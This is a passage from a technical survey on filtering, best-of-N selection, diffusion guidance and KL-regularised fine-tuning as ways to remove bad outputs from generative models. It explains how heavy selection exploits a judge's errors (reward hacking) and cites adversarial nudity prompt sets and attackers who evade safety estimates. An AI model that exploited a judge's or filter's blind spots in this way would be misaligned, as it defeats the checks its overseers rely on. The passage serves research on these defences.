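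The main drawback was the extra draws. At a rejection rate of about a quarter, each accepted sentence should need about 1.4 draws. In practice, the judge rejected 50% to 60% of the sentences that the system proposed while redrawing, so each accepted sentence took 2 to 2.5 draws. This is probably because the judge kept rejecting sentences for some stories, so the system redrew many times on those.

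The strict threshold did little harm to output quality, partly because a story can usually continue in many harmless ways. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of the reliability to this and leave open whether open-ended generation would achieve the same reliability. A factual question, for example, may have only one good answer, and if the judge rejects it, there is no other good answer to select.

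Redwood also tried to improve the judge through adversarial training. Contractors looked for injurious passages that the judge accepted, and Redwood added these to the training data. The time contractors needed to find a new mistake roughly doubled, from 13 minutes to 26 with a software tool and from 20 to 44 without it. The remaining mistakes also seemed less serious, although this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten passages per judge.

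Adversarial training made no difference on the ordinary test set, where every version of the judge missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious continuations. A judge's miss rate therefore applies only to a particular source of outputs. It can be below 0.1% for outputs the model happens to produce, while a person looking for mistakes finds one every half-hour. Choosing outputs for their high scores also selects for the judge's mistakes, even when nobody intends it.

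### Best-of-N

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring of N outputs, so it needs no threshold and suits reward models whose scores only rank answers.

Unlike a filter, best-of-N selection also aims to choose the best of the acceptable outputs. With a judge of overall quality, it would usually choose a church with a straighter spire over one with a crooked spire. But it always returns something, even if all N outputs are bad. With a perfect judge, it returns a bad output with probability q^N, where q is the rate of bad outputs. This is 0.15% for three church pictures and 35% for ten draws at a bad rate of 90%.

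Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, give a rule for the number of draws. If at least a share γ of the outputs is good, then (1/γ) ln(1/ε) draws are enough to include a good one with probability 1 − ε. When 90% of outputs are bad, at most 46 draws are needed for a 99% chance of success. They also ask when a developer can learn from labelled examples to pick out the good output. For yes-or-no standards, they prove that this depends on a measure of how varied the possible standards are. A finite number of examples is enough if this measure is finite and the true standard is among those considered.

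Best-of-N can move the distribution much further than a filter does. Rank the model's outputs by score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single draw is equally likely to land at any rank. The best of N draws falls below rank u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so an output at rank u becomes N × u^(N−1) times as likely as before. Outputs at the very top become N times as likely, and those near the bottom almost disappear. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs gives a KL divergence of

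ln N − (N − 1) / N

This is 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.40 for N = 10 and 3.62 for N = 100.

The calculation assumes that no two outputs have the same score. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is in general an upper bound. The true value can be much lower when many outputs tie. If a perfect judge gives every clean church a 1 and every watermarked one a 0, and the system breaks ties at random, best-of-N behaves almost exactly like a filter, and the best of four moves the distribution by only 0.12 nats.

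The gains from additional draws shrink quickly. If output quality follows a bell curve, picking the best of N draws raises average quality by at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations, even with a perfect judge, according to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). The actual average gain is about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 draws, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

### How harder selection exploits the judge's errors

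With an imperfect judge, more draws can make the result worse. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad but the judge scores it above everything else. A single draw produces it 0.1% of the time. Best-of-N returns it whenever it appears among the N draws, which happens 1% of the time for N = 10, 9.5% for N = 100 and 63% for N = 1,000. The judge is as accurate as before, but choosing the highest score from more draws selects its rare errors more often. This is over-optimisation of the judge, which many papers call reward hacking.

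A threshold filter is much less exposed. It also passes the flawed output, but does not favor it over other accepted outputs. If the filter accepts half of all draws, the flawed output makes up 0.2% of what it delivers, however many draws the system makes.

Choosing the highest-scoring answer can fail even when errors are less extreme than this. Suppose correct and incorrect answers are equally common, correct answers have an average score of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers have an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Among answers that score 2, correct ones are about three times as common as incorrect ones. Among answers that score 5, incorrect ones are twice as common because their scores are more spread out. Drawing more answers raises the highest score, eventually into the range where most answers are incorrect.

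*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct and incorrect answers. Depending on how the scores of correct and incorrect answers are distributed, accuracy can rise steadily with N or eventually fall. Whether a large N is safe therefore depends on the judge's accuracy on the outputs it scores highest, rather than on its average accuracy. A standard test set contains few of these high-scoring outputs.

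In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) stored 512 answers from each of three language models to each of 1,319 school maths problems. They then used a reward model to choose an answer from sets of different sizes. As the sets grew, the average score of the chosen answers kept rising, but the share of them that were correct peaked and then fell.

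The size of the effect depends on the judge. Huang and colleagues ran best-of-N on the same kind of maths problems, using the language model Phi-3-Mini to generate 8,192 answers to each problem and four reward models to score them. They also tested a more cautious selection method of their own.

| Judge | Parameters | Change in accuracy with best-of-N (%) | Change with the cautious method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
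| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The changes are relative to a single draw, with a margin of error of about one. With the weakest judge, choosing from 8,192 answers did worse than a single draw. With the two strongest judges, best-of-N still gained a great deal at this large N, and the cautious method had no clear advantage. The table does not show whether a smaller N would have done even better.

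### Whether best-of-N is the best way to choose

Theorists have studied how much quality a system must lose when its judge is imperfect, and whether best-of-N loses more than necessary. Huang and colleagues conclude that it can, while Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, conclude that it doesn't if N is well chosen. Adam Block co-wrote both papers, and their theorems are compatible because they concern different quantities.

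Huang and colleagues assume that every output has a true numerical quality and measure success by the average quality of the outputs the system returns. They measure the judge's error, ε, as the root-mean-square difference between its score and the true quality over the model's ordinary draws.

Their results also depend on coverage, which is how much probability the original model p gives to the desired outputs. They measure coverage with a coefficient C, the average of π*(x) / p(x) over outputs drawn from the target distribution π*. A large C means poor coverage. If the target is the distribution produced by a perfect yes-or-no filter, C is 1 / (1 − q), which is 1.13 for the church model and 10 when the bad rate q is 90%.

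Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the quality that best-of-N loses relative to the target is

C / N + ε√N

The first term falls as N grows, because more draws are more likely to include an output as good as the target's. The second rises, because more draws turn up more of the judge's errors. Even with the N that best balances the two, the loss in some cases is of order ε^(2/3), whereas the lowest loss that any method can guarantee is of order ε. For an ε of 0.01, these are roughly 0.05 and 0.01.

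Best-of-N falls short because it finds better outputs by raising N, but lowering N is its only protection against the judge's errors. The cautious method from the table adds a second setting so that the two can be adjusted separately. It accepts each output with a probability that increases with its score above a cut-off, which limits how strongly it favours an output with an extreme score. Drawing more outputs then no longer makes the selection stricter.

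Sriraman and Block object that numerical quality scores are often artificial. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons, and nobody observes a true score for a poem or a conversation. So they measure success by win rate, the probability that the selected output beats a fresh draw from the original model, with ties counting as half. They measure the judge's error by how often it puts two draws from the original model in the wrong order. A judge that multiplied every true score by ten would have a large squared error but no ordering errors, and best-of-N would still select the best candidate every time.

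Win rate also limits how much a rare mistake can lower the score. An answer that is better than 99% of the model's outputs has a win rate of about 99%, so missing an even better answer loses at most one percentage point, however good that answer is. If the measure is average quality, the same miss can lower the score a great deal. The cases in which Huang and colleagues show best-of-N doing badly rely on rare outputs of this kind, which have little effect on win rate.

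Under these assumptions, Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method that only samples and scores outputs, up to a logarithmic factor. Which result applies depends on the task. Win rate seems the better measure for a chatbot whose developers see only preferences. Average quality is better when the size of a mistake matters, since win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one the same if both lose the comparison.

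The disagreement largely disappears when the standard is yes-or-no, because average quality is then the share of good outputs, and each additional percentage point of good outputs adds half a point to the win rate. Coverage is also simpler, because the filtered distribution makes every good output more likely by the same factor, 1 / (1 − q), so no output needs a much larger increase than the average. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N is close to optimal when the largest such factor is small and N is well chosen. This guarantee becomes weak when quality is graded, because the target may favour a few excellent outputs by a very large factor.

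Removing bad outputs is a yes-or-no task, so best-of-N is theoretically sound for partial misalignment when N is well chosen. Too large an N can still make results worse, as it did on the maths problems, where accuracy fell even though each answer was also either right or wrong. Both theories predict this, because in each the judge's errors do more harm as N grows.

### Limiting the selection

Sriraman and Block propose a way to stop the decline. The system draws N outputs, keeps the highest-scoring 1/M of them, and returns one of those at random. With M = 10 and N = 1,000, it chooses among the top 100 outputs and returns the flawed one about 1% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-N. As N grows, the method approaches a threshold filter that accepts one output in M. Sriraman and Block show that this filter is the exact solution to an optimisation problem that rewards high scores and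 penalises making outputs more than M times as likely as they were before filtering.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, by Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), softens the selection differently. The system picks among the N outputs at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely. It uses a small set of outputs of known quality to set the weight of the scores, which can be negative if the judge tends to score bad outputs higher.

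An operator who keeps ordinary best-of-N must choose N, and the judge's scores alone are a poor guide. Schweisthal and colleagues estimate the true benefit of each N from past outputs whose results are known, needing only one such result per prompt. Their safer rule uses a confidence interval for each N's improvement over a single draw. It selects the N whose interval has the highest lower end, or N = 1 if no lower end is above zero.

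Another approach is to increase N until an extra draw stops helping. According to *Whether or Where?* (2026), this is safe for a single prompt if true quality rises with the judge's score up to some point and falls beyond it. The benefit of best-of-N then has a single peak, so once an extra draw stops helping, no later one will. An average over many prompts can have several peaks, for instance if easy prompts peak early and hard ones late. An operator who tunes N on the average may then stop at the first peak, or choose an N that is too large for the easy prompts.

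## Steering an output while it is being generated

A filter rejects an output only after it has been fully generated, which wastes the computation used to produce it. Guidance applies the judge during generation, and in a diffusion model the judge can influence every denoising step.

### Classifier guidance

At noise level t, the sampler holds a noisy image

x_t = √α_t x₀ + √(1 − α_t) ε

where x₀ is a clean image, ε is random noise, and α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The network's estimate of ε tells the sampler which way to move. Apart from a scaling factor, this estimate is the gradient of log p_t(x_t), where p_t is the distribution of noisy images at level t. The gradient is the direction of change that raises a quantity fastest, so each step moves the image towards something the model considers more probable.

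To draw from the filtered distribution, the sampler needs the gradient for that distribution instead. Adding noise to pictures from the filtered distribution gives noisy images with probability

p_t(x_t) r_t(x_t) / Z

Here r_t(x_t) is the probability that the picture is good, given only its noisy version, and Z is the overall share of good outputs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and Z drops out of the gradient because it is the same for every image:

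∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log r_t(x_t)

The original network supplies the first term and the judge supplies the second. In practice the sampler replaces the network's noise estimate ε_θ with

ε_θ − ω √(1 − α_t) ∇ log r_t(x_t)

where ω is the guidance weight. This is classifier guidance, which *SafeCFG* (2024) describes as a way to make early diffusion models follow a label or prompt. With ω = 1, the sampler draws approximately from the filtered distribution.

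The gradient of log r_t is the gradient of r_t divided by r_t, so the push is strongest where a good result looks unlikely. If a half-finished picture of a church is almost certain to turn out clean, r_t is close to 1 and can hardly rise, so the judge barely changes the picture.

A larger ω steers generation more strongly toward pictures with a high r. The resulting distribution is roughly proportional to p(x) r(x)^ω, so at ω = 5 a picture with an r of 0.5 is weighted 1/32 as much as a picture with an r of 1. Yoon and colleagues describe this as a heuristic. They used values of ω from 1 for handwritten digits to 5 for fish photographs.

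### Judging an unfinished picture

Classifier guidance requires a judge that can score noisy images. Yoon and colleagues trained such judges for the digits and the fish by adding noise to the labelled pictures. For the churches, they wanted to start from an existing image classifier trained on clean images. A judge trained this way gives no useful direction when its input is mostly noise, and they found that applying it directly worked poorly.

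They instead applied the judge to the predicted clean image, an idea from an earlier method called universal guidance. The sampler subtracts all the estimated noise at once:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) ε_θ) / √α_t

The judge scores x̂₀, and the system calculates how x_t would have to change to raise that score.

This shortcut has no mathematical guarantee. The predicted clean image is an average of all the pictures that could be under the noise, so it is blurry early in sampling. If half of those pictures had a watermark, the average would have a faint one, and the judge might not score it at 0.5. The scale of the scores matters too. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that a judge that ranks images correctly can still distort the resulting distribution, unless its score is proportional to the true probability that an image is safe.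 A threshold filter needs only the correct ranking and a suitable threshold.

Yoon and colleagues strengthened the guidance in two ways. Backward guidance edits the predicted clean image directly, in five small steps that each raise the judge's score, and then calculates the noise estimate that would have led to the edited image. Recurrence runs each denoising step four times, adding back the same amount of noise that was removed before each repeat. This allows more corrections at each noise level but takes roughly four times the computation.

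With a judge trained on clean images, guidance can also raise the judge's score without improving the picture, much as best-of-N with a large N selects outputs that the judge overrates. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) proposes ways to reduce this problem but concludes that eliminating it requires further training. Even the improved method needs more network evaluations than guidance built into the model by training.

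### Five tasks with a few minutes of labels

Yoon and colleagues tested guidance on five faults. They labelled the pictures themselves, then measured the results on five batches of 500 pictures, or 1,000 for the fish.

| Fault | Labels | Labelling time | Bad rate before | Bad rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten sevens with a crossbar | about 100 | under 2 minutes | 11.9% | 0.42% |
| Watermarks on churches | about 180 | about 3 minutes | 11.4% | 0.76% |
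| Human faces in fish photographs | 60 | up to 3 minutes | 68.6% | 1.0% |
| Broken bedrooms | about 900 | about 15 minutes | 12.6% | 1.36% |
| Stray text in Stable Diffusion | about 600 | up to 5 minutes | 23.7% | 1.24% |

For the churches and the fish, the table gives the number of labels used in training, and the researchers may have looked at more pictures to collect those labels. The watermark figures cover only the logo and web address of the picture agency Shutterstock. A bedroom counted as broken if, for example, the bed was misshapen or the layout of the room was unclear. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the stray text when given the prompt "A photo of a human".

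When bad pictures are rare, most labels go to good ones. Yoon and colleagues dealt with this by training five classifiers to score pictures of churches. They trained each one on the same 30 watermarked pictures and a different random selection of 30 clean ones. The system multiplied the five scores, so one low score could pull the product down. For example, four scores of 0.95 and one of 0.1 give a product of about 0.08.

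With a single judge, 3.02% of the church images still had a watermark. The group of five judges reduced this to 1.36%, and adding recurrence lowered it to 0.76%. A single judge trained on all of the roughly 180 labels did worse than one trained on 60 balanced labels, leaving watermarks on 3.84% of the images.

For the fish, where most pictures were bad, Yoon and colleagues labelled in rounds. They trained a judge on ten pictures with faces and ten without, used it to guide the model, and labelled 20 of the guided pictures, so the new bad examples were ones the guidance had not prevented. The bad rate fell to 17.8% after one round, 7.5% after two and 2.2% after three. Adding backward guidance and recurrence brought it to 1.0%.

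The choice of examples accounted for part of this improvement. When Yoon and colleagues collected all 60 labels at once, using pictures from the unguided model, 6.8% of pictures still had faces, compared with 2.2% when they collected the same number over three rounds. The procedure resembles Redwood's adversarial training, except that the guided model, rather than contractors, finds the judge's mistakes. It is poorly suited to rare faults, because if only 1% of guided pictures are bad, finding ten more bad examples takes about 1,000 labels.

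Needing only a few labels also depended on the judge's earlier training. When Yoon and colleagues trained a bedroom judge from scratch, it correctly classified 71% of broken bedrooms but only 43% of good ones. Guidance with this judge left 15.7% of pictures broken, no better than the 12.6% without guidance, though results varied widely between trials. If those accuracies apply to finished pictures, using the same judge as a filter would have left about 9% broken. A weak filter still helps if it rejects bad outputs more often than good ones, but guidance from a weak judge can make good pictures worse.

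The bad examples can come from sources other than the model. With 30 screenshots of watermarked churches from Shutterstock's website, guidance reduced the bad rate to 1.4%. An operator could use such examples for a fault that the model produces too rarely to collect.

### Guidance compared with filtering

On the fish photographs, Yoon and colleagues also used the first-round judge as a filter. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter accepted 28.2% of draws, and 32.0% of the accepted pictures had faces. Raising the threshold to 0.8 reduced these figures to 25.5% and 29.8%. When the same judge was used for guidance instead, 17.8% of the pictures had faces.

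The judge's error rates can be calculated from these figures. At a threshold of 0.5, 28.2% of draws passed and 32.0% of those were bad, so bad pictures that passed made up 9.0% of all draws. Since 68.6% of all draws were faces, and therefore bad, the judge missed about 13% of the bad pictures. Good pictures made up 31.4% of all draws, but only 19.2% of all draws were good and passed, so the judge wrongly rejected about 39% of the good pictures. With the same false rejection rate, a filter would have needed a miss rate of about 6% to match guidance.

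The false rejection rate was high partly because Yoon and colleagues weighted errors on bad pictures ten times as heavily as errors on good ones during training. This weighting suits guidance, because the sampler can alter a picture that the judge wrongly classifies as bad, whereas a filter has to discard it and draw again.

The two methods also targeted different distributions. With a guidance weight of 5, the sampler favoured high-scoring pictures much more strongly than ordinary filtering does. Yoon and colleagues did not test the closest equivalent, a filter that accepts each picture with probability r⁵. But stricter filtering might not have closed the gap. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removed few of the remaining faces, apparently because the judge had wrongly given many of them high scores.

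A larger problem is that the comparison measured only the share of bad pictures. Strong guidance changes the relative frequencies of acceptable pictures, which a threshold filter preserves, and it could achieve a low share of bad pictures by repeatedly producing the same few kinds of face-free picture. Yoon and colleagues assessed variety only by looking at samples. Their result shows that guidance removed more faces with this judge, but not that it came closer to the filtered distribution.

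The results for bedrooms were less one-sided. At a threshold of 0.5, filtering accepted 74.5% of draws and left 4.16% of pictures broken. At 0.8, it accepted 55.8% and left 2.30% broken. Guidance with the same five judges left 4.56% broken, more than filtering at either threshold, and needed backward guidance and recurrence to reach 1.36%. The filter also had a disadvantage here because it averaged the five scores instead of multiplying them, so a picture with four scores of 0.95 and one of 0.1 averages 0.78 and passes the 0.5 threshold.

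An operator can use both methods by having a filter check pictures that guidance has already steered. The filter would work better with a different judge from the one used for guidance, because the faults that remain are disproportionately ones that the first judge fails to detect.

### Steering away from stored examples

Later methods dispense with training a judge. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, use a stored set of unsafe images. Their method starts from the predicted clean image, an average that combines a safe part and an unsafe part:

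E_data = r_t E_safe + (1 − r_t) E_unsafe

E_safe is the average of the possible safe pictures, and E_unsafe is the average of the possible unsafe ones. Rearranging gives the prediction that the sampler should use:

E_safe = E_data + β (E_data − E_unsafe), with β = (1 − r_t) / r_t

The correction moves the prediction away from the unsafe average. Its weight, β, is 0.11 when the picture has a 90% chance of being safe and 9 when it has a 10% chance. With exact values, the correction is the same as classifier guidance with ω = 1. In a two-dimensional test, halving the weight left some samples in the unsafe region, while doubling it also removed safe samples nearby.

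The exact weight is impossible to compute in practice, because it requires comparing the noisy image at every step with the safe training data, which may contain billions of pictures. Kim, Kim and colleagues instead estimate how close the image is to the stored unsafe examples and multiply the result by a tuned constant. They approximate E_unsafe by averaging the stored images, with more weight on those closest to the current noisy image. They apply the correction only in roughly the first fifth of sampling, because an average of unsafe pictures disrupts fine detail later.

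The safe denoiser was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 515 stored images and 1,000 prompts designed to make the model produce nudity. An automatic classifier called NudeNet flagged 96.2% of the original model's pictures. The safe denoiser reduced this to 63.3%. SAFREE, an existing method that removes the influence of unsafe words from the prompt, reduced it to 60.1%, and the two together reduced it to 46.9%.

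Kim, Kim and Park (2026), in *Safety-Guided Flow*, treat the stored images as a source of repulsion that weakens with distance, and show that the safe denoiser is, up to scaling, a special case. Their theory also favors steering early, because under its assumptions an early push adds more to the final margin of safety than an equal push later. The sampler can stop pushing once the image is safely away from the unsafe region, provided that ordinary denoising does not bring it back. The argument also assumes that the repulsion points away from the unsafe region near its boundary, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

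Their experiments support early steering. The share of unsafe pictures was lowest when guidance covered only the first 20% or 40% of sampling. It rose when they moved the guidance later or spread the same total strength over a longer period.

Another experiment used a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that had memorised its training pictures, with those pictures as the stored examples. Guidance throughout sampling reduced a measure of similarity to the training pictures from 0.437 to 0.317. Stopping the guidance early reduced it almost as much, to 0.328, with much better image quality. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of images differs from a reference set (lower is better), was 41.19 without guidance, 43.07 with guidance throughout and 32.44 when guidance stopped early.

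Steering early is difficult in models that generate a picture in only a few steps. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* (2026) notes that when a model takes four steps, the first 20% of sampling contains no correction step. The paper therefore applied Safety-Guided Flow throughout sampling in its tests with one such model.

### Why fixed negative guidance distorts harmless images

A simpler way to remove a concept is to describe it in words. The network estimates the noise with the user's prompt, with no prompt, and with a negative prompt such as "nudity". The sampler then uses

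ε(prompt) − λ [ε(negative prompt) − ε(no prompt)]

The term in brackets points towards the unwanted concept, and subtracting it moves the picture away from that concept. With a fixed λ, the sampler applies this correction at every step to every picture. If the prompt is for a bowl of fruit, the correction may change the colours or composition even though there is no nudity to remove. Classifier guidance avoids this because its correction shrinks as r_t approaches 1. *SafeCFG* also criticises negative guidance for applying the same strength to clean and unwanted concepts, which degrades clean images. Lowering λ reduces the damage but leaves the model easier to attack.

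Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, adjust the correction at each step. They estimate how strongly the unwanted concept is present from

‖ε(prompt) − ε(no prompt)‖² − ‖ε(prompt) − ε(negative prompt)‖²

The estimate is high when the prompt has a strong effect on the picture and that effect resembles the effect of the negative prompt. The method combines this signal from earlier steps with an estimate based on the predicted clean image. The sampler makes a correction only when the estimate is above a threshold. The basic rule is to make the smallest change that brings the estimate back to the threshold, but Choi and colleagues found that a larger correction worked better in practice.

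On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the new method did better than fixed negative guidance on all six sets of adversarial nudity prompts. On one set, P4D, 85.4% of pictures were unsafe without protection, 33.8% with fixed guidance and 2.6% with the new method. Choi and colleagues also measured how much each method changed pictures for ordinary captions, by FID against the original model's pictures, where a lower score means less change. Fixed guidance scored 51.74 and the new method 36.05. ESD, which erases a concept by fine-tuning the model, scored 53.39 and left 15.2% of the P4D pictures unsafe.

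The advantage on harmless pictures was much smaller with newer models. The FID was 44.77 against 44.81 for fixed guidance on Stable Diffusion XL, and 35.46 against 35.83 on Stable Diffusion 3. The safety advantage persisted, with P4D rates of 6.0% on both models, compared with 20.5% and 13.9% for fixed guidance. Someone must still choose a suitable negative prompt, and Choi and colleagues warn that attackers may find prompts the method's estimate misses.

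*Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) also makes the correction depend on the state of the picture. It argues that existing training-free methods tie the stages of safety control too closely together, and proposes a separate control process that runs during sampling.

### Steering only part of a picture

A correction can also change too much of the image. If a picture shows a weapon on a table, changing the whole image to remove the weapon may spoil the room around it. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) divides a broad concept such as violence into narrower groups, such as blood and weapons. Each group has example words, example images and a safe alternative.

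Their method makes three decisions during sampling:

1. It compares the direction in which the prompt is moving the picture with the direction of the unwanted concept. Once they are similar enough, it switches guidance on for the remaining steps.
2. It uses the network's attention maps, which link parts of the picture to words or example images, to find the affected areas.
3. It pushes those areas away from the unwanted concept and towards the safe alternative, for instance from "naked body" to "clothed person".

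To test the method, Kil and colleagues replaced NudeNet with a vision-language model that sorts pictures into four categories: safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe and no longer relevant to the prompt. RECE, a method that edits the image generator's weights, produced no fully unsafe pictures on the Ring-A-Bell prompt set, so a judge that looked only for nudity could have rated it almost perfect. But 45.6% of its pictures were irrelevant to the prompt. The vision-language model agreed with people on 93.0% of pictures for sexual content, but only 70.0% for harassment.

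On four sets of nudity prompts, between 84.2% and 97.4% of the new method's pictures were safe or partly unsafe, compared with between 70.9% and 87.3% for SAFREE. Without the switch in the first step, guidance ran at every step, and the average rate across seven kinds of harmful content fell from 73.6% to 63.8%. The pictures also matched their prompts less well. Even with the switch, the rate for illegal activity was only 46.7%.

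Kil and colleagues also retested the two methods that use stored images, and got much less favourable results than Kim, Kim and Park did.

| Prompt set | Test | SAFREE alone | With safe denoiser | With Safety-Guided Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | Kim, Kim and Park | 27.8% | 12.7% | 5.1% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Kil and colleagues | 11.4% | 12.7% | 7.6% |
| UnlearnDiff | Kim, Kim and Park | 35.3% | 20.7% | 16.4% |
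| UnlearnDiff | Kil and colleagues | 4.9% | 4.2% | 2.8% |
| MMA-Diffusion | Kim, Kim and Park | 60.1% | 46.9% | 42.3% |
| MMA-Diffusion | Kil and colleagues | 20.2% | 23.7% | 18.6% |

The rows from Kim, Kim and Park give the share of pictures that NudeNet flagged, while those from Kil and colleagues count only fully unsafe pictures. The absolute levels are not comparable, but adding each method should at least change both measures in the same direction. In the retest, the safe denoiser made results slightly worse on two of the three sets, and Safety-Guided Flow improved them slightly. Some of the earlier gains may have come from turning partly unsafe pictures into safe ones, which the retest figures would not show. Differences in sampling settings may also have contributed. Each team was testing its own method against competitors, so an independent comparison would be more informative.

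The comparison with fine-tuning is also unsettled. In Kil and colleagues' test, the new method was safer than ESD on all four nudity sets, but ESD changed ordinary pictures less, with an FID of 4.91 compared with 6.31. Choi and colleagues, however, found ESD more disruptive than their own training-free method. The two papers measured FID in different test set-ups, so only the rankings within each paper are meaningful.

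### Steering text

A language model can be steered by the same principle. Let V be the probability that the finished answer will be good, given the text so far and assuming that the model continues as usual. V plays the same role as r_t for a noisy image. To draw from the filtered distribution, the sampler multiplies the model's probability for each possible next token by

V(text so far + token) / V(text so far)

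Suppose a model begins its answer to a risky request with "Sorry" 40% of the time and "Sure" 60% of the time. All the answers that begin with "Sorry" are good, and so are half of those that begin with "Sure". V, the probability of a good answer, is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 at the start. Guidance raises the probability of "Sorry" to 0.4 / 0.7, or 57%, and lowers that of "Sure" to 43%. If the model does begin with "Sure", guidance at later tokens steers it towards the good half of those answers.

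Multiplying these factors over a whole answer cancels all the intermediate values of V and leaves r(x) divided by the value of V at the start, so each answer has exactly its probability under the filtered distribution. However, V is hard to estimate. A judge trained on complete answers may score unfinished ones inaccurately, just as a judge trained on clean images does with noisy ones. The system could instead have the model complete each candidate several times and judge the results, but doing this for every token would take a great deal of computation.

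Judging segments such as sentences, and redrawing only those that fail, takes less computation than redrawing whole answers. Suppose an answer has ten sentences and each has an independent 5% chance of being bad. Only about 60% of whole answers would pass a perfect filter, so filtering whole answers would require generating about 16.7 sentences for each accepted answer. Checking each sentence as it is generated would require about 10.5.

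However, checking segments does not generally produce the filtered distribution, because a harmless sentence can lead to a bad one. Suppose half of a model's two-sentence stories open with an argument and half with a picnic, and the second sentence describes an injury after 90% of the arguments and 10% of the picnics. If a perfect filter rejects every complete story with an injury, only 10% of the stories that pass open with an argument. If the system instead accepts both openings and redraws only the second sentence, half of the stories still open with an argument, and each of those takes ten attempts on average to get a second sentence without an injury. A judge that estimated V would lower the probability of the argument at the start.

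Some language models work by diffusion, refining a whole passage over several steps instead of writing from left to right, so researchers can adapt image methods to them more directly. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the safe denoiser to text, replacing the gradual noise used for images with random changes to tokens. The equation for the safe prediction still applies, but *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) points out that the exact weight in it is as impractical to compute for text as for images.

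## Alignment fine-tuning and the distribution it aims at

With a suitable reward, alignment fine-tuning aims at the same filtered distribution as filtering or guidance. Korbak and colleagues show this for language models, and the same mathematics applies to images.

### Why reward alone collapses a model

The simplest training objective is the average reward,

Σ P(x) R(x)

where P is the model in training and R(x) is the reward for output x. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the best P puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Suppose a judge of picture quality gives three churches scores of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93. A model that draws them equally often averages 0.94, and a model that draws only the first averages 0.95. Training favours the second model, however small the gap.

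Korbak and colleagues point out that the optimum of reward maximisation is a single output, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly and training explores every possible text. They cite earlier work in which reward maximisation made translations, summaries, dialogue and code less fluent or less varied.

When many outputs tie for the highest reward, as clean pictures of churches do under a watermark judge, the result depends on how training proceeds. In a simple model, each output has its own adjustable score, and training raises the average reward by following its gradient. A clean picture's score then rises in proportion to its current probability. If one clean church starts out twice as likely as another, its score rises twice as fast, so the gap between them widens even though the judge rates them equally.

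*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the problem to the average-reward objective itself. *MaD-RL* (2026) found in experiments at Meta that the most widely used post-training methods reduce variety by concentrating probability on one kind of output.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

The KL penalty that RLHF normally adds changes the objective to

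Σ P(x) R(x) − β KL(P‖p)

The coefficient β sets how much reward a given departure from p must earn. Writing out the divergence and collecting the terms gives

−β Σ P(x) ln [ P(x) / ( p(x) e^(R(x)/β) ) ]

The product p(x) e^(R(x)/β) does not generally add up to one over all outputs. Let Z be its total, and define

P*(x) = p(x) e^(R(x)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

β ln Z − β KL(P‖P*)

Only the second term depends on P, and the objective is highest when the divergence in that term is zero, so the optimal P is P*. Outputs with the same reward keep their original relative probabilities under P*, so the clean churches, which are tied on reward, do too.

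If the reward is R(x) = β ln r(x), where r(x) is again the probability that x is good, then the factor e^(R(x)/β) becomes r(x), Z becomes the chance that a single draw is good, and P* is the filtered distribution. Korbak and colleagues give the case β = 1, where the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. If a developer keeps ln r(x) as the reward and lowers β, the optimal distribution weights each output by r(x)^(1/β). Here 1/β is equivalent to the guidance weight ω, so a β of 0.2 corresponds to the weight of 5 that Yoon and colleagues used for the fish.

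### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

The same formula is Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, the evidence is that the output is good, and r(x) is the probability of that evidence given the output. P* is the posterior, the distribution of outputs given that they are good. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), treats alignment in general as conditioning a pre-trained model on evidence about human preferences.

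This view separates the choice of a target from the method of reaching it. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word. Let b(x) be 1 if a text x contains no curse word and 0 otherwise. (The paper prints these values reversed, evidently by mistake.) The target is p(x)b(x) divided by its sum over all texts. An operator can reach it by filtering, which is a form of sampling-based inference. A developer can instead search for the weights whose distribution comes closest to the target. This is variational inference, and KL-regularised training is an instance of it.

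Filtering and alignment fine-tuning share the errors that come from the judge. If the judge mistakes the name of the English town Scunthorpe for a curse word, the target distribution is wrong, and both a filtered model and a fine-tuned one will avoid mentioning the town. Fine-tuning can also fail because of poor training, even when the target is correct and a filter would have reached it.

### What a finite penalty leaves behind

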